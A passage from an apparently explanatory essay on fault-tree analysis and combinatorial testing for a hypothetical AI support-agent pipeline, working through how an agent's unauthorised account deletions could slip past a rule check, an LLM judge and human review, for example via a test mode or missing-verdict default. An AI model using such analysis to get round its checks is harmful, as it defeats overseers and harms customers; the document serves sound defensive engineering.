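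| Unexpected with error | A car's vision system misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background | The judge misreads slang that was absent from the test data |

The modes help a team choose a remedy. Smith and colleagues expect that prevention, through better training data and objectives, can largely manage the expected modes, while the unexpected ones depend more on detection and recovery at runtime. They intend the modes for use alongside FMEA, do not claim that the list is complete, and leave interactions between components out of scope. An analyst who finds the judge "expected and accurate" in the table's first row still has to trace what else must go wrong to cause the hazard, and a fault tree is better suited to that.

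### Building the fault tree

The hazard at the top of a fault tree is called its top event. According to Vesely and colleagues, a top event that is too general makes the analysis unmanageable, and one that is too specific gives too narrow a view. Analysts of the Minuteman missile needed only three trees, one each for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a faulty launch.

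"Something goes wrong with an account" would be too general for the support agent. The tree below covers an unauthorised deletion of a kind that breaks a fixed rule, such as a customer closing a partner's account. Both the rule check and the judge should stop it. Five events matter:

- A: the language model proposes the unauthorised deletion.
- R: the rule check misses it.
- J: the judge misses it and approves.
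- E: the judge escalates it to a member of staff.
- Q: that reviewer wrongly approves it.

Working backward, the analyst asks what must have been true just before the deletion. The model had proposed it, the rule check had not stopped it, and neither had the judge stage. The judge stage can let a proposal through in two ways: the judge approves it, or the judge escalates it and the reviewer approves. With a dot for "and" and a plus sign for "or", the hazard is

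H = A·R·(J + E·Q)

Multiplying out gives A·R·J + A·R·E·Q. Each product is a minimal cut set, a set of events that together produce the hazard but would not if any one of them were missing.

This step can be partly automated. In HiP-HOPS, the method that Sharvia and Papadopoulos extend, engineers state how each component's wrong outputs result from its own malfunctions and from wrong inputs. Software then follows the connections backward from the system's output and assembles the tree. The engineers still have to supply the failure modes, so any mode missing from the worksheet will also be missing from the tree.

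### Adding a common cause

So far the tree treats R and J as separate events with separate causes. Now suppose the pipeline has a test mode in which the rule check and the judge record their verdicts but do not enforce them, and someone leaves this mode on in production. This configuration error, C, disables both checks at once.

*Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials* (2023) gives the usual treatment. Calculations on fault trees assume that the basic events are independent. Where two are not, the analyst should find their common cause and put it into the tree as an event that both branches share. C therefore appears twice:

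```
Unauthorised deletion executed (AND)
├── A  Model proposes it
├── X  Rule check does not stop it (OR)
│   ├── R  Rule check misses it
│   └── C  Test mode left on
└── Y  Judge stage does not stop it (OR)
    ├── J  Judge approves it
    ├── C  Test mode left on
    └── Escalated and approved (AND)
        ├── E  Judge escalates it
        └── Q  Reviewer wrongly approves
```

An analyst can extract the minimal cut sets with a procedure called MOCUS, which Jahanian (2025) works through by hand in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*. The procedure starts at the top of the fault tree and replaces each gate with its inputs. The inputs of an AND gate stay in one row, while an OR gate splits the row into one row for each input.

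| Step | Rows |
|---|---|
| Replace the top event | {A, X, Y} |
| Replace X | {A, R, Y}, {A, C, Y} |
| Replace Y | {A, R, J}, {A, R, C}, {A, R, E, Q}, {A, C, J}, {A, C}, {A, C, E, Q} |
| Delete rows that contain a smaller row | {A, C}, {A, R, J}, {A, R, E, Q} |

In the third step, {A, C, C} becomes {A, C}, because an event listed twice in the same set is still one event. The last step removes {A, R, C}, {A, C, J} and {A, C, E, Q}, because each contains A and C, which are sufficient by themselves to cause the hazard.

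The illustrative probabilities, given that A has occurred, are R = J = 0.01, E = 0.05, Q = 0.2 and C = 0.001.

| Minimal cut set | Calculation, given A | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, C} | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 83% |
| {A, R, J} | 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.0001 | 8% |
| {A, R, E, Q} | 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2 | 0.0001 | 8% |
| Total | | 0.0012 | |

C is the least likely of the five events after A, yet it accounts for about 83% of the risk because A and C together are enough to cause the hazard. Halving C's probability would lower the total risk by about 42%, compared with about 8% for halving the rule check's miss rate. Adding another safeguard that test mode also disables would not reduce C's contribution. Having the deletion tool refuse any proposal that lacks an enforced verdict from both checks would help more. {A, C} would then no longer be a cut set, since the tool would have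 to fail too.

Adding the probabilities of the cut sets slightly overstates the total when several can occur together. Here the exact figure is 0.0011998, so the difference is negligible. Multiplying probabilities also assumes that R and J are otherwise independent, which the team would have to check by measurement. A tendency of two models to fail on the same requests may be harder to draw as an event than a shared setting.

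### Faults that persist and requests that differ

The probability of C needs a different interpretation from that of R. The rule check either misses a proposal or does not, whereas test mode stays on until someone notices. Jahanian calls a fault that goes undetected between periodic tests "dormant". If repairs are quick, the share of time for which it is present is

q = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ), or about λτ/2 when λτ is small

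Here λ is the rate at which the fault arises and τ is the time between tests. If someone leaves test mode on about once every 500 days, and an automatic check for this runs daily, q is about 0.001, the value in the table. With a weekly check, q is about 0.007 and C accounts for 97% of the risk. With an hourly check, q is about 0.00004 and C's share drops to 17%.

Dormant faults also cause harm in clusters. Suppose the model makes 10 unauthorised proposals of this kind a day. The cut sets without C let through about one deletion every 500 days. Test mode also comes on about once every 500 days, but it stays on for half a day on average and lets through about five deletions each time.

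The type of request changes the result even more. An account owner who says "I'm done with this" breaks no fixed rule, so the rule check can't catch a misreading of that request, and R is 1. The cut sets become {A, C}, {A, J} and {A, E, Q}. With the other values unchanged, the probability after A is about 0.021, and C contributes only 5% of it. The judge and the reviewers now deserve most of the attention. A single average value for R would hide this difference, so the two kinds of request need separate trees, or at least separate branches.

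The busy afternoon, when half of the judge's verdicts came late, belongs in the branch for misread requests. Let L be a late verdict and M the missing-verdict setting. This adds the combination {A, L, M} to the branch. M was in place the whole time, so its probability was 1 and only A and L still had to coincide. High load changes the probability of L, so the analyst can either calculate the branch separately for a quiet hour and a busy one, or add high load as a condition that must hold before a late verdict can occur.

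### Faults that a workaround hides

An analyst who lists only failures will overlook some combinations. Suppose the retriever has a bug that mixes up accounts after two customers merge theirs. Nobody finds the cause, but an engineer adds a workaround that makes the action check refuse every deletion of a merged account. A year later, customers complain that they cannot close merged accounts, and another engineer removes the restriction, which allows the bug to lead to the hazard.

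Anthropic removed a workaround that had been hiding a compiler bug. The bug belongs on the worksheet, and "the restriction fails to apply" might be there too. But the removal is not a failure mode, because it was a planned change that did exactly what its author intended.

Fault trees can include such events through a house-shaped symbol, which Vesely and colleagues list for a normally expected event that is not itself a fault, such as a change of operating phase. Suppose B is the retriever's bug, P is the removal of the restriction, and G is a deletion request for a merged account. An ordinary AND gate can represent the combination B·P·G. While the restriction is in place, P is 0 and this branch contributes nothing. Before approving the removal, the team sets P to 1 and recalculates the tree. Only B and G are then needed to propose deleting the wrong account.

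This requires a list of workarounds, with the reason for each. Often nobody knows everything that a workaround hides. The analyst can then enter "unknown fault behind this restriction" as an undeveloped event, which the handbook marks with a diamond and uses only for events that are minor or about which too little is known. An undeveloped event has no useful probability, but it is a reason to test the change on a copy of the pipeline, with merged accounts in the test data.

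### When a working component contributes to the hazard

In the trees so far, an additional failure never prevents the top event. Such a tree is coherent if every event in it can affect whether the top event occurs. A tree is non-coherent when working components, as well as failed ones, contribute to the top event. Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews explain in *Prime Implicants for Modularised Non-coherent Fault Trees Using Binary Decision Diagrams* that a tree with only AND and OR gates is always coherent, and that a NOT gate is likely to make it non-coherent. They point out that in a non-coherent tree, the recovery of a failed component can cause the system to fail.

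If the deletion tool breaks down while test mode is on, unauthorised proposals pass the disabled checks and wait in a queue. When an engineer repairs the tool, it works through the queue and deletes the accounts. If D means "the tool is out of order" and ¬ means "not", the hazard is A·C·¬D.

In non-coherent trees, the counterpart of a minimal cut set is a prime implicant, a minimal combination of conditions, failed or working, that is sufficient for the top event. Engineers can use the prime implicant {A, C, ¬D} to order the repairs. They need to turn off test mode and have the queue cleared before they restore the tool. Sharvia and Papadopoulos cite this use, in which the component whose working state appears in the prime implicant is repaired last. An analyst who dropped ¬D would get {A, C} and lose the repair order.

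Prime implicants can also bring out combinations that are not visible in the original formula. Suppose the company fixes the missing-verdict setting, so that a simple keyword filter decides whenever the judge is unavailable. Let U mean that the judge is unavailable, K that the filter misses the deletion and J that the judge does. For a misread request, and leaving out C and the reviewer, the hazard after A is

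U·K + ¬U·J

There are three prime implicants, although the formula has only two terms:

| Prime implicant, given A | Meaning | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| {U, K} | The filter decides and misses the case | Improve the filter or give the judge more capacity |
| {¬U, J} | The judge decides and misses the case | If the judge develops a known blind spot, switch it off and use the filter |
| {K, J} | Both would miss the case | Neither more capacity nor switching helps; the case needs another safeguard |

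Analysts derive {K, J} using the consensus law. If one event causes the hazard when U holds, and another causes it when U does not, the two events together cause it whether or not U holds. Switching off the judge puts the system in what Sharvia and Papadopoulos, following earlier work, call an "island of success", a safe state that engineers reach by deliberately making one more component fail. A coherent tree does not show this option.

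Engineers disagree about whether a fault tree should include working components as causes of failure. In *The use of not logic in fault tree analysis*, Andrews (2008) notes that engineers are generally discouraged from using NOT gates, because these gates let a working component contribute to system failure. One objection is that such a dependence is a sign of bad design, so the team should change the design instead of modelling the dependence. Another is that reliable components work nearly all the time, so the probability that one is working is close to 1 and the analyst can leave it out. Sharvia and Papadopoulos reply that this is untrue under stress, and give the example of an electricity supply in a storm.

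The busy-afternoon example supports their reply. Let U be 0.5, K 0.05 and J 0.01. The exact probability is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.03. If the analyst treats the judge as always available in the second term, the sum is 0.035, about 17% too high. This error overestimates the risk and is probably smaller than the uncertainty in K and J. For a support agent, then, NOT gates are useful mainly for finding repair orders and fallback options, and only slightly for getting more accurate probabilities.

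Prime implicants should not be read too literally. Jahanian analyses a gas leak in which an isolation valve should close automatically. If it fails to close, gas escapes and may ignite. If it closes, pressure builds up behind it, and a relief valve has to open. The consensus law yields a third combination, in which there is a leak, the relief valve fails and an ignition source is present, whatever the isolation valve does. Jahanian considers this combination correct but unrealistic, because the position of the isolation valve is settled before the relief valve matters. Adding it to the other two also counts some cases twice. With his values of 0.05 for each failure, the sum is 0.002625 instead of the exact 0.0025. Including {K, J} in a sum would cause the same double counting, but it is still useful on a list because it describes requests that would get past either safeguard.

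### How much detail to include

A list with one row per component is quick to write, but it hides interactions. With a single row for "judge fails", the analyst would not separate wrong approvals from escalations and late verdicts, and would miss the reviewer's part and the missing-verdict setting. The list can also lead to wrong probabilities. Suppose the analyst reduces the tree with C to two events, "rule check lets it through" with a probability of 0.011 and "judge stage lets it through" with 0.021. Their product is about 0.00023, less than a fifth of the correct 0.0012, because both events include C and the analyst has treated them as independent.

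A list of failure modes can also be too detailed. A team that gives every misleading phrase its own failure mode may never finish. Vesely and colleagues say that identifying all the failure modes of any reasonably complex system is laborious and probably unnecessary, and that identifying all their combinations is "a truly Herculean task". In their amplifier example, they group 28 separate modes into a single category of miscellaneous failures and count it as critical. This keeps the worksheet short without assuming that the unexamined modes are harmless.

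Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews simplify large fault trees by looking for modules, which are branches whose basic events appear nowhere else in the tree. An analyst can solve a module separately and replace it with one event. In the support agent, "escalated and approved" is a module, so a single event with a probability of 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 can replace it without changing the result. The judge stage is not a module, because C also appears under the rule check. A branch that shares nothing with the rest of the tree therefore needs little detail, but anything that several branches share, such as a setting, a data source or a model version, needs its own event.

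The team should also split a failure mode when its variants have different effects or when different checks would detect them, and can otherwise keep the variants together. The list will still allow far more combinations than anyone can examine, so the team will have to choose which ones to examine.

### Why software has no standard list of failures

Hardware analysts have the advantage of failure figures that transfer reasonably well from one product to the next if the part and its working conditions are similar. Vesely and colleagues assign a percentage to each of an amplifier's main failure modes, assuming prior experience with that type of amplifier. In a worked example, Jahanian calculates that a sensor is out of action about 0.09% of the time, given a failure rate of 5 per 100 million hours, a test every four years that reveals the fault, and an eight-hour repair time.

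Software components lack this kind of record for several reasons. A valve can stick or leak in any plant, but the ways a judge can fail depend on the task it has in a particular pipeline and on what the next stage does with its answer. General prompts such as omission and wrong timing apply across products, but they don't include failure frequencies.

Copies of a program do not provide independent evidence. A thousand valves yield a failure rate because they wear out at different times, but a thousand copies of the same judge have the same blind spots. Software also does not wear out, so a bug is present from release, and how often it causes a failure depends on how often the triggering input arrives.

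A component's miss rate can therefore change even when the component does not. Suppose the judge misses 0.5% of ordinary cases and 10.5% of hard ones, and 5% of cases are hard. Its overall miss rate is 1%, the value of J above. If a new group of customers raises the share of hard cases to 20%, the rate becomes 2.5%. After a model update, measurements of the old version no longer describe the component in use, since the new version may have a different miss rate for each type of case.

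The probabilities in a pipeline's fault tree are therefore measurements of one version on one mix of requests, and the team should record the version, date and test set with each one. Before acting on the probabilities, the team can check how much they would have to change to alter the decision. In the tree with C, test mode supplies more than half of the risk as long as C is above 0.0002. If R and J are both 0.02 instead of 0.01, test mode's share falls from 83% to about 63%, and it remains the first thing to fix. If C is 0.0001, test mode's share is only a third. The team would therefore learn more from checking how often test mode has been left on than from measuring the judge's miss rate again.

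## Choosing which combinations to examine

A fault tree covers only combinations whose parts are already on the worksheet. To find the others, the team has to run the pipeline under unusual settings, but even a small pipeline has too many combinations of settings to test them all. The team can calculate how few tests will include every pair or triple of settings, and can use records of past software failures to estimate how large the combinations need to be. Older industries have rules for ignoring unlikely coincidences, but some of these rules are risky for software.

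### Half a million settings

The support agent has eight components and four operating conditions, so a test can vary twelve factors. Suppose the team gives each factor three values, with 0 for the usual state:

| Factor | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Right workflow | Wrong workflow | No workflow chosen |
| Retriever | Right record | Another customer's record | No record |
| Input filter | Works | Misses a manipulation | Blocks a harmless message |
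| Language model | Proposes what the customer wants | Proposes an unwanted deletion | Proposes nothing |
| Action check | Enforces its rules | Ownership rule missing | Works from outdated rules |
| Judge | Right verdict | Wrong approval | No verdict in time |
| Human review | Right decision | Wrong approval | Case expires |
| Monitor | Alerts on time | Threshold too high | Switched off |
| Load | Usual | Very low | Double |
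| Input length | Medium | Short | Long |
| Model version | Current | Previous | Next |
| Hardware platform | A | B | C |

There are 3¹² = 531,441 ways to set all twelve factors. A t-way combination fixes the values of only t factors and ignores the rest. With n factors of v values each, the number of t-way combinations is

C(n,t)·v^t, where C(n,t) = n!/(t!(n−t)!)

C(n,t) is the number of ways to pick t factors out of n. Twelve factors form C(12,2) = 66 pairs. Each factor has three values, so each pair can take 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of values, which makes 594 two-way combinations. The same calculation gives 5,940 three-way and 40,095 four-way combinations.

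### Covering many combinations with few tests

Every test sets all twelve factors, so it contains 66 two-way, 220 three-way and 495 four-way combinations. A covering array is a set of tests in which every t-way combination of values appears at least once. It needs at least v^t tests, where v is the number of values each factor can take. With three values per factor, for example, any two factors can combine in nine ways, and each test contains only one of them, so covering every pair takes at least nine tests.

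For four factors, nine tests are also enough. Grömping (2026) prints such an array in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, and it is easy to build by hand. The nine rows list every pair of values for factors 1 and 4. Factor 2 is the sum of factors 1 and 4, and factor 3 is the sum of factors 2 and 4. Both sums start again at 0 after 2, so 3 becomes 0 and 4 becomes 1. Any two values in a row determine the other two, so no pair of values can occur twice in the same two columns, and the nine rows must contain all nine pairs.

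This arrangement no longer works with a fifth factor. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) lists the smallest possible arrays for three-valued factors, which have 11 tests for five factors and 14 for ten. Twelve factors therefore need at least 14 tests, because deleting two columns from an array for twelve factors leaves an array for ten.

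Fifteen tests, built partly from the small array, are enough for twelve factors. The factors form four groups of three, in the order of the table above, and each group corresponds to one factor in the small array. In tests 1 to 9, all three factors in a group take the value of the corresponding factor. This covers every pair of values for factors in different groups, and the equal pairs within each group. In tests 10 to 15, the factors in each group take the values 0, 1 and 2 in the six possible orders, one per test, which covers the unequal pairs.

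| Test | Four factors | Twelve factors, in four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0 0 0 | 000 000 000 000 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 0 | 111 111 111 000 |
| 3 | 2 2 2 0 | 222 222 222 000 |
| 4 | 0 1 2 1 | 000 111 222 111 |
| 5 | 1 2 0 1 | 111 222 000 111 |
| 6 | 2 0 1 1 | 222 000 111 111 |
| 7 | 0 2 1 2 | 000 222 111 222 |
| 8 | 1 0 2 2 | 111 000 222 222 |
| 9 | 2 1 0 2 | 222 111 000 222 |
| 10 | | 012 012 012 012 |
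| 11 | | 120 120 120 120 |
| 12 | | 201 201 201 201 |
| 13 | | 021 021 021 021 |
| 14 | | 102 102 102 102 |
| 15 | | 210 210 210 210 |

Larger combinations take more tests. For this case, mathematicians have had arrays of the following sizes since the mid-2000s or earlier, and later searches may have found smaller ones:

| Combinations covered | Number of combinations | Minimum v^t | Tests in a known array |
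|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way | 594 | 9 | 15 |
| Three-way | 5,940 | 27 | 57 |
| Four-way | 40,095 | 81 | 237 |
| All twelve factors | 531,441 | 531,441 | 531,441 |

Engineers normally use software to build the arrays. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) names several tools, including PICT and ACTS, which comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The mathematician Charles Colbourn kept online tables of the smallest known sizes, but Grömping reports that these went offline in 2025. She keeps a copy and is writing software to build the arrays, since the tables give their sizes but only hints about how to construct them.

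The order of the tests matters if time may run out. Here the first nine tests contain 522 of the 594 pairs, or 88%.

### When one fault hides another

A test can contain a combination without exercising it. On the busy afternoon, the language model proposed an unwanted deletion and the judge returned no verdict in time. Only test 14 contains this pair of failures, but in that test the router also picks the wrong workflow and the input filter blocks a harmless message. The language model never receives the message, so it proposes nothing for the judge to review. The team would mark the pair as tested and miss the setting that counts a missing verdict as approval.

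Adding a copy of test 14 with the router and the input filter in their usual state solves this case. Any fault that stops a request early has the same effect on later stages, so the team could also test such faults separately and leave them out of the array. Grömping describes a related problem in which one setting leaves another factor with no valid value, and arrays for that situation need special construction.

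To detect hidden combinations, the team can log which stages each request reached and count a pair as tested only if both values took effect. For ordinary programs, NIST recommends a similar check using branch coverage, the share of alternative paths through the code that the tests ran. If a covering array leaves many branches unused, the testers have chosen the wrong factors or values.

### The interaction rule

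The choice between 15 tests and 237 depends on how many factors usually combine to cause a failure. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to hold together to trigger each failure. In their example, a microwave oven fails when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes, so the number is two.

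They analysed 329 error reports from the development and integration testing of a large data-management system at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, and compared them with results from earlier studies:

| Software | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 recalls | 97% needed one or two conditions; the most complex needed four |
| Mozilla browser and Apache server | Bug databases for early releases | More than 70% needed one or two; none needed more than six |
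| Remote Agent, planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe | Bugs that pairwise tests detected | Over 80% of two classes of planning bug, but about half of engine and interface bugs |
| POSIX operating-system functions | 15 commercial systems | Testing single values triggered more than 80% of detected errors |

The number of failures seemed to fall roughly as a power law with each added condition, though Kuhn and colleagues say many more data sets would be needed to establish this. Failures in finished products were not clearly harder to trigger than failures during development, although they had expected this because testing should have removed the easy ones. The medical-device failures were in fact easier to trigger than those in the development projects. This result fits poorly with the view of Avižienis and colleagues that most faults remaining in large software depend on rare and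 intricate conditions.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes an "interaction rule", in which one or two factors cause most failures and progressively fewer failures need three or more. NIST has found similar distributions in other applications and knows of no failure that involved more than six factors. If a program's failures all involve at most t factors, testing every t-way combination is in some sense as good as testing everything. NIST cites several studies in which four-way to six-way tests found every fault that exhaustive testing found, but it does not guarantee this result.

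*Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* (Kacker and Kuhn, 2016) offers an explanation for the observed distribution. Its model closely reproduces that distribution under assumptions about how many conditions a program's branches depend on and what share of combinations testers have already tried.

The evidence has gaps. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 233 had too little information to count the conditions. A failure that needs five conditions is harder to describe than one that needs a single wrong setting, so the uncounted recalls may well include more of the complicated cases. But Kuhn and colleagues counted doubtful conditions as necessary in the browser and server data, so some of the high counts there may be overestimates. Much of the work also comes from one group of researchers around NIST.

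Work on configurable software gives some further support. Most of the faults that *T-Wise Presence Condition Coverage and Sampling for Configurable Systems* (2022) uses to compare test sets depend on switching a single feature on or off, although some depend on three features.

Train-control software gave a much less favourable result. In *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020), two-way tests found an average of 52% of deliberately inserted faults, three-way tests 57% and four-way tests 60%. The paper suggests that faults may involve more factors than people had thought, but calls the result inconclusive. The numbers also fit another possibility it mentions, that detection depends on choosing the right continuous values. If a fault appears only when a speed is between 41 and 42, testing 20, 40 and 60 will miss it in any combination. Going from two-way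 to four-way tests added only 8 percentage points, so five-way tests might not add much either.

### Does the rule hold for AI pipelines?

For this rule, Kuhn and colleagues counted only the conditions that expose a fault already in the program. In Claude's compiler failure, for example, only the batch size or configuration would count, because the bug and the missing workaround were already part of the program. Kuhn and colleagues likewise count the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket as a one-condition failure, since the rocket only had to move sideways faster than Ariane 4 had. So a maximum of six triggering conditions does not imply a maximum of six faults and conditions together.

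Deep learning bugs often seem to involve several faults at once. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) examined 305 bugs and found 547 faults, an average of 1.8 per bug, with a maximum of 13. Typical faults were a wrong activation function (a formula inside the network) and badly prepared data. These figures count faults per bug, so they do not contradict the interaction rule, but they show why it may be wrong to assume that a failure involves only one fault and a few conditions.

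Kacker and Kuhn's explanation also applies to only part of a pipeline. It fits the router, the action check and the code that handles a missing verdict, because each branch in them depends on a few conditions. A language model has no such branch for deciding whether a customer wants to close a ticket. Its answer can depend on every word of the conversation, so there is no comparable reason to expect only a few factors to matter.

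Kuhn and colleagues limit their argument to software whose variables have few distinct values and whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. They suggest dividing continuous variables into classes, on the assumption that if one value in a class works, the others do too. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) applies this approach to the inputs and outputs of models, which also requires dividing continuous factors into a finite set of values. Load and input length are easy enough to divide, but a customer's message has no natural list of factors. The team might choose language, politeness and ambiguity, and still put "I'm done with this" and "close it, please" in the same class, although the judge handles only one correctly.

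Even the meaning of "all pairs" depends on how the team defines the factors. *M³-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, makes this point about changes to the image and the text. Suppose the image and the text can each be changed in three ways, at three levels of strength. If "image change" and "text change" are two factors with nine values each, covering all pairs takes 81 tests. If the kind and level of change are separate factors, there are four factors with three values each, and nine tests cover all pairs. A team could truthfully report full two-way coverage under either definition, but under the second it would have skipped 72 of the 81 combinations of image and text changes.

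Researchers have also looked for combinations inside the model. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), the DeepCT method tracks which combinations of neurons (the units of a neural network) its tests have activated, but this can take a lot of computing in large models. *M³-Test* cites evidence that higher neuron coverage does not always reveal more defects. It therefore judges a set of tests by the failures they expose on altered versions of requests that the model originally handles correctly.

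*TestifAI* (2026) aims to predict the effect of several simultaneous changes to a model's input. It notes that combinatorial testing assumes most failures involve few changes, and that covering combinations does not by itself predict what the model will do when many changes coincide. Nobody seems to have published a count like Kuhn's for language-model pipelines, showing how many conditions each of several hundred failures required.

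An array covers the timing and order of events only if the team includes them as factors. For example, it includes the idle session that exposed the Claude Code fault of 2026 only if idle time is a factor. Similarly, it includes a verdict that arrives after the deletion instead of before it only if the order of those two events is a factor. The team can add such factors for event orders it already suspects, but the array will not include any others.

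A team can collect some evidence of its own by testing every combination of the five factors that act directly on the support agent's proposed deletions: the language model, the action check, the judge, human review and load. With three values each, these factors have only 3⁵ = 243 combinations. If every failure in these tests also occurs when just two of the factors have unusual values, testing pairs is probably enough for this part of the pipeline. Even one failure that needs three unusual values is a reason to move to the 57-test array for all twelve factors.

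### What random outputs cost

So far, a single run has been enough for each test. A language model can answer the same message correctly a hundred times and wrongly the next time. If a failure occurs with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. To make this 95%, the team needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

It takes 299 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, and 2,995 for one that occurs in 0.1%. Running each of the 531,441 full combinations of component settings 299 times would take about 159 million runs.

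Repeating a covering array takes far fewer runs, but choosing settings at random takes fewer still. Suppose a particular pair of values causes a failure in 1% of the runs that contain it. If the team picks all twelve values at random for every run, that pair appears in one run in nine, and the failure in one run in 900. About 2,700 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it. Running the 15-test array 299 times takes 4,485 runs.

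| Size of the failing combination | Array, one run per test | Array, 299 runs per test | Random settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors | 15 | 4,485 | about 2,700 |
| Three factors | 57 | 17,043 | about 8,100 |
| Four factors | 237 | 70,863 | about 24,300 |
| All twelve factors | 531,441 | 158,900,859 | about 159 million |

For components that always behave the same, however, the covering array needs only 15 tests to include every pair, while random settings need about 80 for a 95% chance of including them all. Covering arrays are therefore most useful for the fixed parts of a pipeline, such as rules, timeouts and default settings. For the language model, varying the settings from run to run works better than repeating the same few, and also allows a different wording each time. Faults that stop a request early are as much of a problem with random settings as with an array.

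A team can also save runs by mocking, which means supplying a fixed answer in place of the model's own. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) uses mocking to test how an agent's model works with its memory, knowledge and tools. On the busy afternoon, about 1 proposal in 1,000 led to an unwanted deletion, so the team would need 2,995 runs of the real pipeline under the same load for a 95% chance of seeing one. If the team supplies the unwanted proposal and withholds the judge's verdict, one run exposes the bad setting. However, mocking does not measure how often the real model makes such a proposal, or whether the real judge tends to be wrong about the same messages.

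### Rules for leaving combinations out

HAZOP teams often refuse to discuss "double jeopardy". *HAZOP Challenges Explained* (Hume, 2024) defines this as two unrelated initiating events that occur simultaneously. An initiating event is one that starts a chain leading to harm. In one of Hume's examples, a heat exchanger tube ruptures at the same time as the instruments' compressed air supply fails. The Process Improvement Institute, a safety consultancy, puts the chance of two such events happening at nearly the same instant at about 1 in 10,000 per year.

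People can easily apply the rule too broadly. The institute stresses that an initiating event followed by the failure of a safeguard is not double jeopardy, since every serious scenario in a HAZOP has that form. H2Tools, a website on hydrogen safety, describes a plant where the study team resisted considering scenarios with several failures. The plant had worked this way for years, and none of its many auditors and inspectors had challenged it. Primatech, another consultancy, warns that teams that ignore multiple failures may miss important scenarios and underestimate risks.

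Even true double events deserve some attention. The institute's example is a reactor that receives too much catalyst just as its stirrer fails. It admits HAZOP is not good at finding such cases, but its leaders discuss any that a team member raises, reasoning that the person has probably seen it happen.

Nuclear regulators require designs to meet a different rule, the single-failure criterion. The safety system must still do its job if any one of its components fails during an accident. If one event disables several components, that counts as a single failure.

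Applying the criterion to the support agent gives useful results without any probabilities. Suppose the language model proposes deleting a partner's account. If either the rule check or the judge fails, the other can still stop the deletion. But if someone leaves test mode on, both checks stop working at once, so the design does not meet the criterion. The design also fails the criterion for a misread request from the account's owner, because a single wrong approval by the judge lets the deletion through. The criterion does not cover cases where the rule check and the judge fail separately on the same request.

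Analysts with a fault tree can instead drop every minimal cut set whose probability is below some threshold. In the tree with test mode, a threshold of 0.0005 for each proposal of this kind keeps test mode (0.001) and drops two sets (0.0001 each), which removes 17% of the calculated risk. In a larger tree, the small sets can together outweigh the ones that remain. For example, 500 sets at 0.00001 each add up to roughly 0.005, about four times the total for the tree with test mode. The team should therefore add up the probabilities of the sets it drops.

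| Combination | Excluding double jeopardy | Single-failure criterion | Probability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated faults, each lasting a minute, overlap | Leaves it out | Leaves it out | Usually leaves it out |
| Test mode disables two checks | Keeps it: one cause | Keeps it: one event | Keeps it at 0.001 |
| Rule check and judge miss the same request | Keeps it: safeguards fail after an initiating event | Leaves it out | Depends on the threshold |
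| Missing-verdict setting meets a late verdict | Often leaves it out by mistake | Leaves it out if the setting counts as a second failure | Keeps it if the calculation includes how long the setting has been in place |

### Why latent faults escape the double-jeopardy rule

The double-jeopardy rule makes sense when both events are brief. Suppose two unrelated faults each occur once every 10 days on average and last one minute. The chance that they overlap within a 30-day period is about 1 in 2,400.

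A latent fault is different because it waits. If it stays in place for T days and its trigger arrives at random, on average every m days, the chance that they meet is

1 − e^(−T/m)

For a fault that lasts 30 days and a trigger that arrives every 10 days on average, the probability that the trigger arrives while the fault is present is 1 − e^(−3), or about 95%. The two events are as unrelated as in the previous example, and each still begins only rarely, but they are very likely to coincide because the fault lasts so long.

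| Time until someone finds the fault | Chance that the trigger arrives first |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | 5% |
| 1 day | 10% |
| 10 days | 63% |
| 30 days | 95% |

The formula assumes that triggers arrive independently and at a steady rate. If they come in bursts of five, with an average of 50 days between bursts, the chance of a trigger during a 30-day fault drops to about 45%. If triggers are independent and steady but 30 days is the average fault duration, with most faults shorter and a few much longer (an exponential distribution), the chance is 75%. Neither figure is low enough to justify leaving the combination out.

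A fault and its trigger can coincide without causing the hazard. In the support agent, the missing-verdict setting and a busy spell cause harm only if the language model also proposes an unwanted deletion. At the busy afternoon's rate of 1 in 1,000, a spell with 1,000 proposals has a 63% chance of producing at least one unauthorised deletion. The chance of harm within the 30 days is then about 85%.

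Safety engineers disagree on whether an undetected fault followed by a second failure counts as double jeopardy. Hume's definition requires the events to be simultaneous, so it excludes latent faults. The Process Improvement Institute also uses the term when one cause arose much earlier and nobody discovered it. A team that combines the institute's wider definition with a strict rule against examining double jeopardy will discard the combinations most likely to occur. The US military's 1980 FMEA standard is safer on this point because it requires the analyst to add a second failure whenever the first is undetectable.

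### A test plan for the support agent

The team can start with the combinations it has already identified, which are the cut sets from the fault trees and each latent fault on the worksheet paired with each condition that could expose it. It tests these individually, whatever their calculated probability, because each test takes only a run or two with mocked answers.

The plan then runs all 243 combinations of settings for the five factors closest to the deletion, again with mocked answers, and the 15-test array for all twelve factors, plus the extra copy of test 14. Finally, it makes about 2,700 runs with random settings and the real language model and judge restored. The plan takes around 3,000 runs in total. It would probably miss a pair that fails once in 10,000 runs, and most failures that need four particular values and are rare even when those values are present.

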